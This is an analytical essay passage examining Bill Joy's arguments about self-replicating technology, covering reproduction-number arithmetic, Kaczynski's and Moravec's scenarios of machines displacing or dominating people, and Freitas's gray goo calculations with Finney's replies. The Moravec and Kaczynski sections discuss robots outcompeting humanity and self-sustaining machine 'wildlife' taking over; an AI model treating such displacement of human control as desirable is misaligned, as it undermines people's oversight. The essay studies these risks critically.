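Brown and Duguid make the same point without the mathematics when they write that replication depends on its environment. They quote Merkle's remark that artificial replicators work in carefully controlled surroundings, so they expect the first replicating machines to be weak and easy to control. This reasoning doesn't apply to engineered organisms, whose ancestors already lived in the wild. Brown and Duguid give the example of *taxifolia*, a seaweed that escaped through aquarium pipes and spread over the sea floor off France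 and California. Its R there was clearly above 1, yet it posed no threat to human life. A runaway requires an R above 1, but whether it is a catastrophe depends on what each copy does.

### Growth against response

People can stop a growing population of replicators by preventing more than a fraction 1 − 1/R of the copying, which brings R below 1. That fraction is a third at R = 1.5, half at R = 2, and nine tenths at R = 10. Joy set the standard too high when he compared recalling a replicator to eradicating every mosquito, because a population shrinks long before anyone has found its last member.

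An outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship in 2026 prompted a calculation of this kind. The virus can pass from person to person and kills 20 to 50 percent of patients in some settings. In *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) took R = 2.12 from an earlier outbreak in Argentina and simulated outbreaks starting from one infected person in an ordinary population. More than 70 percent of them died out within four months without intervention, largely because most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. Isolating more than half of all cases as soon as symptoms began raised the figure above 90 percent. At R = 3.35, the same result required isolating more than 70 percent of cases. The formula 1 − 1/R gives almost the same thresholds, 53 and 70 percent.

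At R = 2.12, isolating just over half of cases was enough to make an outbreak of 50 or more unlikely if isolation began immediately. Marziano and colleagues found that if it began 30 days late, it had to reach 80 percent of cases. People still have time to respond to the virus, because about 23 days pass between one patient's symptoms and the next patient's. A machine that copied itself every hour would go through some 550 generations in that time.

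Recognizing an outbreak can matter as much as speed. Hartfield and Alizon compare two escapes of smallpox from laboratories in Birmingham, England. In 1966, when the disease was no longer present in Britain, doctors did not recognize it until about the 45th case. They estimate that by nine cases the outbreak was already almost certain not to die out by chance. In 1978, health workers quickly isolated the first patient and the one person she had infected, and the disease spread no further.

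So replicators do not always spread faster than people can respond. Joy needs only the weaker claim that someone might build one that does, which is mathematically possible. Such a replicator would need an R well above 1 and a generation time shorter than the time people take to notice it and act. Joy also claims that no defense could be ready beforehand, which needs separate support.

### Access and amplification

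Joy combines the claim that individuals will be able to cause mass destruction with the claim that whatever they release will multiply, though either can be true without the other.

Theodore Kaczynski's bombs could not copy themselves. He worked alone, and by Joy's account his bombs killed three people over 17 years and wounded many others. Even if KMD let a person like Kaczynski destroy a city, someone would have to make another bomb for each further explosion. If police stopped half the attackers, they would prevent about half the deaths.

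The smallpox escapes in Birmingham involved a virus that could copy itself but that few people could access. It came from a laboratory with specialist staff, and nobody had to intend harm. A government's secret stock of a contagious germ is dangerous in the same way, even if few people know how to produce it.

The mad biologist in *The White Plague* has both, and so did the person who wrote the "I love you" computer virus. In May 2000, a few weeks after Joy's essay appeared, the virus spread from a student's computer in Manila and, as Brown and Duguid recall, crippled computers around the world. One person with a cheap machine had started a worldwide epidemic, but each copy did too little harm for the epidemic to amount to mass destruction.

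Access and copying make each other more dangerous. If n people each release a replicator, the chance that at least one line takes hold is 1 − qⁿ, where q is the chance that a single line dies out. Wider access raises n, and a higher R lowers q. At R = 1.1, a single release takes hold about 18 percent of the time, but at least one of ten releases does so about 86 percent of the time. If R is 1 or less, q is 1, and no number of releases will start a runaway.

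Copying may also give a small group access to a replicator that only a large state program could design. Joy touches on this when he explains that the United States gave up biological weapons because they would take enormous effort to create, but rogue nations or terrorists could then easily duplicate them. A thief who steals a living germ, unlike one who steals an atomic bomb, can produce more without knowing how anyone made the first.

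However, Joy's account of malicious use conflicts with his account of accidents. He writes that an attacker need not be suicidal to release a destructive nanotechnological device, because its makers could limit it to a certain region or to people with certain genes. A device that reliably kept to these limits would be under control in the most important respect, and its harm would be bounded. If the limits were unreliable, an attacker who wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to use it. Unlimited harm therefore requires an accident, a mistaken attacker, or one willing to die with everyone else.

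### Bombs, fires and the atmosphere

In contrasting a bomb with a bot, Joy overlooks how neutrons multiply inside a nuclear bomb. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. The average number that do is the reproduction number for neutrons, and a bomb explodes only if that number is above 1. Getting from one neutron to enough to split a kilogram of uranium takes about 80 doublings, which a bomb completes in about a millionth of a second. In the late 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard rediscovered the mathematics of how surnames die out while working out how chain reactions behave.

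The reaction stops when its own heat blows the uranium apart. Neutrons then escape without hitting another nucleus, and R falls below 1. The surrounding air and soil contain almost nothing that could keep the reaction going, so the people who build a bomb decide how much fuel it will have. A replicator that can live outdoors gets its fuel from its surroundings. This difference in where the fuel is supports Joy's worry, but both processes multiply.

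Even a chain reaction in uranium depends on the surroundings. About two billion years ago, when natural uranium contained a larger share of uranium-235, an ore deposit at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, sustained a chain reaction by itself. Uranium ore with today's composition would not do so without special materials to slow the neutrons.

Fire is closer to what Joy fears, because it spreads by burning whatever fuel it reaches. In a dry forest, each burning tree may ignite more than one other, while after a week of rain it may ignite none. Anyone with a match can start a forest fire, by accident or on purpose. The damage doesn't depend on the size of the match, and the fire may move faster than the people fighting it. Fire combined easy access with amplification long before anyone thought of GNR. It has not threatened humanity as a whole because rivers, roads and bare ground divide its fuel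 into patches, and firefighters clear more gaps. A plague that spreads among travelers, or a machine that can digest any living thing, would meet fewer gaps.

Some physicists feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, a fuel with no gaps to stop the reaction from spreading. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Teller raised the possibility at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. A fission bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, and the energy they released might make neighboring nuclei fuse in turn. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low.

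Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in 1946. They reasoned that the burning could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. The fusing nuclei would heat the electrons around them, and the electrons would give off X-rays that carry energy away through the air. The three found that the losses always exceeded the gains. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and a safety factor above 1 corresponds to an R below 1.

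The margin was smaller at higher temperatures, so physicists raised the question again when they planned hydrogen bombs. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily such nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the experimenters were not told directly what the data were for. Their measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. A later analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could carry a spreading nuclear explosion under any circumstances.

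Joy tells the story of the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere to show that scientists press on despite danger, and the dates partly support him. The test was in July 1945, a year before the full report on the risk and before anyone had measured the relevant reaction rates. But the physicists also identified the condition under which the reaction would sustain itself in open air, and then calculated whether the air met it. To support his argument, Joy would need the same calculation for each kind of replicator.

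That calculation is harder for replicators, partly because there are so many possible designs and partly because some can mutate. At R = 0.9, an escaped replicator leaves nine descendants on average before its line ends, and any of them might carry a mutation that raises R above 1. Suppose a thousand escape, and one copy in 10,000 has such a mutation. They will make about 9,000 copies before dying out, so there is a better than even chance of at least one mutant whose line can grow.

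## What the essay borrows from Kaczynski and Moravec

Before he mentions replication, Joy describes two other ways machines might displace people, one taken from Theodore Kaczynski and the other from Hans Moravec, and quotes both at length. Either could happen even if no machine ever copied itself, so a reader who rejects the argument about runaway copying still has to address these scenarios.

### Kaczynski on dependence

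*The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that Kaczynski, an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley, came to despise industrial civilization, resigned and moved to a cabin in the Montana woods. In 1995 he sent two newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), signed "FC", and threatened to step up his killings unless they printed it. The FBI favored printing it, hoping to identify the author, and The Washington Post published it as a pullout that September. Kaczynski's brother read it and grew suspicious.

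Readers of Kurzweil's book learn that Kaczynski wrote the passage only when they turn the page. Joy began handing friends the book and watching them find out. He saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage," and he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his argument. But he calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he might easily have been the next target.

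The essay quotes paragraphs 172 to 174 of Kaczynski's manifesto. In them, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people, so nobody needs to work. People then either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control over the machines.

In the first case, Kaczynski expects people to let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better. Society meanwhile grows so complicated that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. He does not expect people to choose to hand over power, or machines to seize it. People could still turn the machines off, but they would depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide."

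Earlier in the manifesto, Kaczynski explains why people don't stop partway. He gives the example of the car, which a University of Washington lecturer included in a set of extracts presented beside Joy's essay. At first nobody had to own a car, and a driver could go farther and faster than a walker. Then cities spread out around the car until most people could no longer walk to work. Kaczynski argues that each new device looks desirable when considered alone, and that people decide about each one separately.

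Kaczynski's first case does not require replication. Suppose a country relied on a single computer to run its farms, hospitals and power stations, and nobody understood its decisions well enough to replace them. The case would apply in full even if the computer could not manufacture anything. People would know where the computer was and have a working switch, but they would depend on it too much to turn it off. With a runaway replicator, people lose control because they cannot find and destroy every copy.

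Kaczynski shows that people would be at the mercy of machines they depend on, but not that the machines would treat them badly. City dwellers already depend on water pipes and power lines that they could not shut off for long without many deaths, but this does not put the pipes and power lines in control. Kaczynski's machines differ because they make choices that people can no longer check. But he concedes that nobody can guess how such machines would behave.

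In the second case, a tiny elite controls the large machines, and everyone else, no longer needed for work, becomes a burden. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a humane one might reduce the birth rate until they died out. A kindly one might keep them healthy and occupied, and use psychological or biological methods to treat anyone who was discontented. Kaczynski compares these people to domestic animals.

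This second case is hard to reconcile with Joy's fear that knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) will empower lone individuals, and Joy doesn't discuss the conflict. Kaczynski expects power to concentrate in an elite with better techniques for controlling everyone else. Both could happen at different times or with different technologies, but an elite with that much control would be well placed to catch a lone attacker.

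Joy's quotation stops just before a paragraph in which Kaczynski supposes that researchers fail to develop artificial intelligence. In that scenario, machines take over only the simpler work. More and more people cannot find jobs, and those who do must be better trained, more specialized and more docile. So Kaczynski's pessimism did not depend on intelligent machines, let alone self-copying ones.

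Joy treats Kaczynski's passage as a warning about unintended consequences, which he blames on the complexity of the systems people interfere with. His examples are antibiotic resistance in bacteria, DDT resistance in mosquitoes, and drug resistance in malaria parasites. In all three, resistance spread because the survivors reproduced, so the examples illustrate Joy's later argument about self-replication much better than they illustrate Kaczynski's.

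### Moravec on competition

Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, expects competition to displace people even if the robots aren't hostile. In the passage Joy quotes, robot industries in a completely free market compete with one another for matter, energy and space. Their bidding raises prices until people can't afford the necessities of life and are "squeezed out of existence."

Moravec (1993) had given a different account in *The Age of Robots*, also under the heading "The Short Run." He expected the price of food and manufactured goods to plummet, but people would still go without because they would have no wages. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could buy. In both accounts, people are in trouble because they have nothing left to sell.

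The outcome depends on whether household income keeps up with prices. If the price of necessities doubles every ten years, a household that has a fixed income and spends 40 percent of it on necessities can no longer afford them after about 13 years. If its income is instead a constant share of the robot industries' earnings, and those earnings rise as fast as prices, it can afford them indefinitely. The number of robots and whether they build one another affect this only through prices and earnings.

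Moravec therefore suggested, in a passage Joy also quotes, that governments could gain a reprieve by taxing the robot industries and supporting people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. In 1993 he had proposed providing this support through social security, by gradually lowering the retirement age toward birth. He also mentioned that James Albus, a government automation expert, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. Robots would have no vote, and voters would require every company to have laws built into its software, including a duty to act together against any company that broke them.

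Moravec saw weaknesses in the plan. A community that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away. Companies competing for customers would also build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers." This comes close to Kaczynski's kindly elite, though Moravec describes as retirement what Kaczynski calls domestication. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Platt objected that such a system seemed fundamentally unstable. Moravec replied, "It is unstable," and said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws.

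Joy calls Moravec's account "a textbook dystopia." The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) took from Moravec the prospect of "a long, idyllic retirement" for humanity by 2050. Moravec was cheerful about what would follow the retirement. He told Platt that robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents' generation. He thought they might even re-create past people in simulation. Joy also uses the image of children, but to reject the idea of downloading minds into machines, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children."

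Joy and Moravec disagree here more about what is worth preserving than about what will happen. Moravec's consolation also depends on which machines take over. Intelligent robots that had learned from people might carry on something people value, but gray goo would only copy itself.

Moravec did discuss replication elsewhere. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that machines would eventually handle their own "maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement", after which culture could evolve without human biology. He told Platt that a company might send a small colony of robots into space to build everything they needed, including more robots, from local ores and sunlight. If the parent company then failed, the colony would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife." He did not expect humanity to last long after that, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless."

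That is closer to Joy's fear, but it comes at a later stage than the one described in the passage Joy quotes. Even in space, Moravec expected these beings to propagate "less by reproduction than reconstruction", redesigning themselves instead of making copies.

### The marsupials

Moravec supports his economic argument with an analogy. He says that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example is South America, which was once populated by marsupials, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. The northern species had slightly more effective metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing.

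New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) retold this familiar story from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who described how each continent had separately evolved its own shrews, weasels, cats and dogs. Each also had a saber-toothed predator, one placental and the other marsupial. Because the animals were so similar, their meeting looks like a controlled trial of which design was better.

The fossil record is more complicated, partly because the southern mammals included placentals as well as marsupials. *The latitudinal diversity gradient in South American mammals revisited* dates the ancestors of sloths and armadillos there to about 65 million years ago, a group of rodents to 41 million and monkeys to 29 million. Marsupials had therefore lived beside these placental mammals for tens of millions of years before the isthmus rose.

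The exchange was also much slower than Moravec says, and it ran in both directions. Northern carnivores reached South America between nine and three million years ago, according to *No evidence for niche competition*, a 2024 study. *Influence of continental history on the ecological specialization and macroevolutionary processes* describes a continuous interchange after the land bridge formed, with many groups crossing between the continents. Slightly more than half of South America's mammals today do not have northern origins.

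The best test of Moravec's analogy is the fate of the large southern predators, the sparassodonts, because they most resembled the newcomers. They were close relatives of the marsupials, and *Diversity and disparity of sparassodonts (Metatheria)* reports that they weighed from less than one kilogram to about 150. Their extinction rate rose while northern carnivores were arriving, so for years competition was the obvious explanation.

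The 2024 study found no evidence that competition for the same niche killed off the southern saber-tooth. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* (2022) tested whether sparassodonts as a group died out faster when there were more kinds of northern carnivore, and found that they did not. An earlier researcher had also considered carnivorous opossums and giant flightless birds as possible replacements. Opossums are marsupials, so some of these candidates belonged to the side that was supposed to have lost.

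These findings don't rule out competition, because species counts are a poor guide to how many animals there were, and the two studies cover predators, not all southern mammals. But they remove the support for the claim that better-designed animals won quickly and almost completely. The economic argument loses its most vivid example but is otherwise unaffected, because people and robot industries would compete through prices, unlike the animals of the Pliocene.

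Moravec's analogy also introduces the idea of reproduction, which his economic argument doesn't contain. The northern mammals could spread through South America only by breeding, so a reader who pictures robots as those mammals will naturally picture them multiplying, although the passage is about industries.

### Whether growth in a market is replication

Moravec's argument holds whether or not robot-run companies replicate. Such a company can build factories that build more factories, but a single company could also grow large enough to buy up all the farmland without founding another.

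At Stanford, Moravec described the mechanism with an example that involved no replicators. In the transcript on organism.earth, he says that a company that makes one process slightly better can grow at another's expense. He recalled the slogan "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate," which American manufacturers heard in the 1980s when they were losing to Japan. The old-style industries disappeared because their rivals could make things more cheaply.

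Replication would mainly affect how quickly robots replaced human workers. If robots built the factories that built more robots, robot industries could grow without waiting for human labor, and people would have less time to arrange the taxes and laws that Moravec recommends. But people could lose their livelihoods even if the robots stayed under control, building others only when their owners ordered them and stopping when the order was filled.

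### How Joy combines the three dangers

Joy adds runaway self-replication to these arguments without separating it from them. He uses it to explain why people should have worried sooner about a group of scenarios, two of which don't involve replication.

| Danger | How people lose | Why they cannot easily reverse it | Would a ban on self-copying machines prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Machines make decisions that people no longer can | Switching them off would be ruinous | No |
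| Competition | Robot industries outbid people for necessities | People have little left to bargain with except votes | No, though it might slow it |
| Runaway copying | Replicators consume or infect what people need to live | Copies spread faster than people can stop them | Yes, if everyone obeyed it |

Joy first presents Kaczynski's argument that whole societies might drift into dependence on machines. A page later, he uses Kaczynski as an example of what one angry person can do: "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." This leads to the engineered plague, which is dangerous because it replicates. The remark concerns Kaczynski's willingness to kill, which has no bearing on whether he was right about dependence.

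When Joy returns to Moravec's argument, he changes it from competition between businesses and people to competition between two breeding populations. Moravec wrote about "robotic industries", but Joy says Moravec believes that people may not survive an encounter with "the superior robot species." A species reproduces, and Joy's next lines are about how soon an intelligent robot might make copies of itself.

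The three dangers could reinforce one another, and Joy could have argued this openly. Companies under pressure from competitors would have a reason to build machines that copy themselves, since these might be the cheapest way to expand. If people then came to depend on such machines, they would hesitate to destroy them even when the machines began to spread. Arguments about what people could do without would delay a response that needed to be fast.

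Joy borrowed Kaczynski's description of the danger but not his conclusion. Kaczynski held that people cannot keep one part of modern technology, such as medicine, and get rid of the rest, because it is all a single system. Joy's proposal of relinquishment assumes that people can give up only the most dangerous technologies. That is easier to imagine for replicators, which people can define and perhaps ban, than for dependence on machines, which builds up through thousands of useful devices.

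### The scenario of merging with machines

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, criticized Joy's choice of sources. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that Joy cited only Moravec on superintelligent machines, perhaps because Moravec's view was the most frightening available. More said Joy "never discusses" Kurzweil's alternative, in which people gradually add computer and robotic technology to themselves, so that no separate race of machines would exist to displace them.

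This is not quite fair. Joy calls downloading human consciousness into machines the "second dream of robotics" and answers that the result would probably not be human in any sense we understand. He had even flown to Los Angeles to discuss merging with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured. Nor would Kaczynski have been, since in his argument people lose control because each step is gradual and they get used to it. (More also has Joy overhearing Kurzweil and Moravec in the hotel bar, where Kurzweil was in fact talking to Searle.)

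Max More is right that Joy doesn't consider whether merging with machines would keep people from being displaced. If people could improve themselves as fast as robots improved, they might keep earning a living, which would answer Moravec's economic argument. Merging would do less to address dependence on machines, because a person with machinery in their brain is harder to separate from it than a person with a computer on their desk.

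Merging with machines would help against some replicators but not others. Moravec said at Stanford that downloading was one way to escape engineered diseases, since people could "just become non-biological." A virus cannot infect someone who has no cells, but a molecular machine that could take apart a computer for its materials would still endanger anyone living in one.

### Kaczynski's self-propagating systems

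Kaczynski noticed that Joy had quoted him. The front matter of *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, includes Joy's account of showing the passage to friends. In his *Forward to Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski lists Joy with the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner as evidence that fear of technological progress is not eccentric. He observes that these three mainly fear physical disaster and replacement by machines, and he cites other writers on the loss of human dignity. He concludes that only the collapse of technological civilization can avert something worse, which is far from anything Joy proposed.

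In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, Kaczynski (2011) sets out a more general theory of self-propagating systems, which he defines as systems that tend to promote their own survival and propagation. They may do this by growing indefinitely in size or power, or by giving rise to new systems with some of their traits. His examples include organisms, wolf packs, beehives, corporations, nations and political parties.

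The definition covers much more than self-replication. It would include a company that only grows, and a political party that inspires a partly similar one abroad, even if the second party inspires no others. Moravec's robot industries are therefore self-propagating systems whether or not they copy themselves.

Kaczynski offers seven propositions, which he says he cannot prove but finds plausible:

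1. Wherever there are enough resources, self-propagating systems will arise, and natural selection will give them increasingly sophisticated ways of surviving and spreading.
2. In the short term, selection favors systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for the long-term consequences.
3. Systems that form part of a larger one tend to become dependent on it and on the conditions inside it.
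4. The difficulty of moving and communicating limits how large a region one system can cover.
5. For human groups, this is the only consistent limit, and selection produces some groups that come close to it.
6. With modern transport and communication, some groups will therefore span the globe. The same would be true of machines if they replaced people.
7. Power will then be concentrated in a small number of global systems.

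He illustrates the second proposition with rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more land can feed more people and raise a bigger army. One that saves its trees for the future is conquered before it can benefit from them. Soon only the reckless kingdoms are left, and they all collapse when the forest is gone.

Kaczynski expects a few global systems, using modern technology, to compete until they push the climate, air and oceans beyond the limits within which complex life evolved. Only simple organisms such as bacteria and algae may survive. He suggests that astronomers may have detected no other civilizations because each one that reaches our stage destroys itself by the same process.

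Kaczynski considers the objection that the cells of an animal cooperate, so the parts of a world system might too. He replies that evolution produced this cooperation over millions of generations, each with many individuals to select from. There would be only dozens or hundreds of global systems, and the failure of any one could bring down the rest, so selection would have no time to produce restraint. But selection among so few systems would also do little to ensure that all of them were reckless. Joy's favorite precedent counts against Kaczynski, since the United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally and no rival eliminated it. Kaczynski could answer that those weapons offered little advantage, but then his theory applies only where restraint means giving up a substantial advantage.

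Moravec, like Kaczynski, expected machines to compete and Darwinian selection to be "the final arbiter," but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought that long-lived machines with vast memories would remember who had cheated them, so trustworthy ones would prosper. Kaczynski thought the cheats and gamblers would win before their reputations could hurt them, and that machines that replaced people would go on to destroy themselves as well.

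Joy's replicators would be dangerous because there are so many of them, whereas Kaczynski's global systems are dangerous because they are few and each is powerful. Kaczynski's catastrophe also requires rivals, or at least factions, and systems that have been through natural selection. Gray goo could consume the living world without a single competitor, and a replicator could be deadly even if it copied itself perfectly and never evolved.

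In a note, Kaczynski credits Joy with pointing out that tiny self-propagating systems, biological or not, might devastate the world whether or not any global systems exist. He worries about amateurs altering the genes of microorganisms, and argues that many tiny risks can add up to a substantial one. If a million people each ran an independent one-in-a-million risk of starting a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 percent. These people would not have to be competing for anything, and one escaped line with a reproduction number above 1 might be enough.

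## Nanotechnology and the gray goo scenario

In the gray goo scenario, replicators destroy living things by using them as material for more replicators. They are not intelligent and carry no disease, so all the damage comes from copying. The scenario therefore tests Joy's argument about self-replication in its simplest form.

The gray goo scenario starts from Eric Drexler's assembler, a programmable machine smaller than a bacterium, with an arm that holds a reactive molecule against a workpiece until the two bond. By repeating this step, an assembler could build many kinds of things, but one alone would be of little use, because an arm that added a million carbon atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond.

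Self-replication removes that obstacle. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagines a replicator in a bottle of chemicals that builds a copy of itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours there are more than 68 billion replicators. He writes that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals had not run out long before.

### Where Drexler's words end and Joy's begin

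In a later chapter on dangers, Drexler considers replicators loose in the environment. He says that early ones could beat the most advanced modern organisms. Artificial "plants" could crowd out real ones with leaves that nothing can eat, and artificial "bacteria" that eat anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The "plants" would kill by taking up light and space, and only the "bacteria" would consume other living things.

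The passage Joy quotes from Drexler ends with the sentence that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." The next sentence, about a depressing ending and "a simple laboratory accident," is Joy's own. The two are easy to confuse. In April 2000, Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the NASA study of lunar factories, printed Joy's sentence straight after Drexler's without crediting Joy.

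Joy also dropped two sentences from the middle of the passage without marking the gap. In them, Drexler says that people have evolved to love a world rich in living things, so they have no reason to value gray goo merely because it could spread. He adds that preventing it would prove our evolutionary superiority. Drexler does not say anywhere in the passage that the accident would be simple.

### How fast one replicator could multiply

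Drexler gave no calculation for his "matter of days." Freitas (2000) published the first detailed one within weeks of Joy's essay, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, and "biovorous" means life-eating.

Freitas starts with the smallest replicator he thinks could work, which has two of Drexler's molecular arms and a simple computer. It contains about 70 million atoms and has a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, about the same as the smallest viable cell. Each arm makes about a million placements a second, and Freitas allows 100 seconds for a complete copy. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves, and they can digest only certain foods.

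The supply of carbon sets the replicators' final mass. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon, roughly 23 percent of their total mass of 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. Replicators made mainly of diamond-like material could therefore reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. That is 7 × 10³² times the mass of the first replicator, or about 109 doublings.

Freitas puts the time at about 7,600 seconds, which is less than 109 times 100. The difference comes from his growth formula,

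M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the replication time. In this formula the mass grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, every 100 seconds, and 76 such steps are enough. It assumes that each part of a half-built replicator goes to work as soon as it is finished. Freitas expects that in practice a replicator would usually be complete before it started copying. In that case the 109 doublings take 10,900 seconds, or about three hours instead of two.

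Even at the slower pace of the replicator in Drexler's bottle, 109 doublings would take only about 30 hours. But these times hold only if every replicator always has raw material within reach, contains nothing scarce and never overheats.

### Distance and ingredients

Replicators would have to reach a forest before they could consume it. Freitas assumes that they drift at about 10 meters a second, the average speed of the wind. From a single starting point, they would need about a month to cover the globe. With 10,000 release points spread evenly around the world, they would need six hours, and with a million, 40 minutes.

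The laboratory accident Joy describes would start in one place, so on Freitas's figures the replicators would take weeks to spread around the world, however quickly they copied themselves. Freitas concludes that distance does not rule out a very fast catastrophe, since an attacker could scatter replicators from aircraft.

Scarce elements would slow the copying. Sulfur makes up as much as 8 percent of some published designs by weight but only about 0.2 percent of the human body. Such a replicator might need 41 times as long to collect its sulfur as it would from material that perfectly matched its own composition. A copy would then take more than an hour, and 109 doublings would take about five days. Freitas thinks careful designers could avoid most shortages by choosing other materials.

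He worries more about replicators consuming living things than rock because replicators need energy. The plants and other life on a typical square meter of land hold about ten times as much usable chemical energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day, while ordinary rock holds very little. He calculates that solar-powered replicators made of minerals would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, even if they covered every continent from the start.

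### Waste heat

Freitas's most important limit is heat. Building anything molecule by molecule gives off some, and if replicators built too fast they would boil or burn their own food. He calculates how long the last doubling must take if the Earth's surface is to stay at or below a temperature T:

t = E / (AεσT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat released in the last doubling, A is the Earth's surface area, ε is a measure of how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and S is the power of the incoming sunlight. The denominator is the rate at which the Earth can get rid of extra heat. In this simplified model without greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the surface at about 281 kelvins (8°C).

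Freitas assumes that building replicators releases 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, which is Drexler's estimate for chemistry not designed to save energy. He concludes that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the world by about 4°C, which is near the level that climate scientists would notice at once.

The 20-month figure covers only the last doubling, which Freitas calculates would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, at 285 kelvins. Each earlier doubling releases half as much heat as the one after it and takes half as long, so all the doublings together take about twice as long as the last. Freitas states this rule and applies it to a second example, a world at 300 kelvins, where he gives about seven months for the last 17 or so doublings. By the same rule, the 20 months should be more than three years.

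A larger error works in the opposite direction. Freitas's figures imply that the last doubling alone would release 5 × 10²³ joules, but he also calculates that burning every living thing on Earth would release only about 10²³ joules. The replicators could draw more energy from the sun, but his formula already counts all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The discrepancy arises because he applies Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram to all living matter. Drexler's estimate was for finished product, and less than a quarter of the living matter would become product. If the extra heat from the whole process is 10²³ joules, the times are much shorter.

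| Average surface temperature | Freitas's time for the last doubling | Time for all doublings by his rule | Time if the extra heat totals 10²³ joules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 285 K (12°C) | 19 months | More than 3 years | About 4 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | Nearly 4 months | 7 to 8 months | About 3 weeks |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | About 3 weeks | About 3 days |

By this arithmetic, Drexler's "matter of days" is possible only if the replicators heat the Earth's surface to about the boiling point of water. Freitas notes that above that temperature they could no longer use chemistry that needs liquid water at normal pressure.

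The estimate is rough in other ways. Freitas points out that if all the heat spread evenly through the oceans and land, they would warm by about a hundredth of a degree. He does not expect it to spread evenly, because the replicators would sit on vegetation in a layer of still air, which conducts heat badly. Using the lower figure of 10²³ joules, he separately calculates that a process lasting six months, not far from the corrected four, would produce a temperature difference of about 4°C across a layer of still air one centimeter thick.

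Heat would slow the final stages of gray goo and make them detectable, but it would not stop them. In the 300-kelvin example, replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds reach the heat limit when they have converted about 0.001 percent of living matter. Replicators slow enough to stay cool would have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimates would require removing between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's living matter each year.

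### Finney's objections

Freitas concluded that people would have plenty of warning and could mount an effective defense. Within weeks, the programmer Hal Finney responded in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), praising Freitas's numbers but calling his conclusion about safety "highly misleading."

Finney thought the 20-month case made no sense. The replicators would take that long only to avoid raising the world's temperature noticeably, but people would notice the destruction of New York even without a rise in temperature. Replicators that slow down to avoid detection must have a designer who wanted them hidden, so this case doesn't fit the accident Joy feared. Accidental replicators would copy themselves as fast as they could and overheat one place after another, which would be far more conspicuous.

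Finney also challenged the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Green plants use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture, and Drexler thought that 0.1 might be possible in theory. Finney noted that at 10 megajoules, Freitas's estimate would fall from seven months to about three weeks. With the corrected heat total, the estimate is three weeks even at 100 megajoules, so a replicator that used 10 might need only a few days at the same temperature.

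Finney's last objection was that detecting gray goo would not be enough to stop it. Freitas's defenses included a fleet of tiny robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney saw a mismatch between defenders that sophisticated and attackers less efficient than grass. He wrote that gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone could build such a system. This is a fair criticism of Freitas's optimism, but it assumes that somebody could build the goo long before the defense.

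### Replicators in the air

Freitas also considered replicators that would not consume living things. If they consisted only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, they could take all their materials from the air and their energy from sunlight. Their waste heat would then be no use as a warning, because they would release only energy that had already reached Earth as sunlight.

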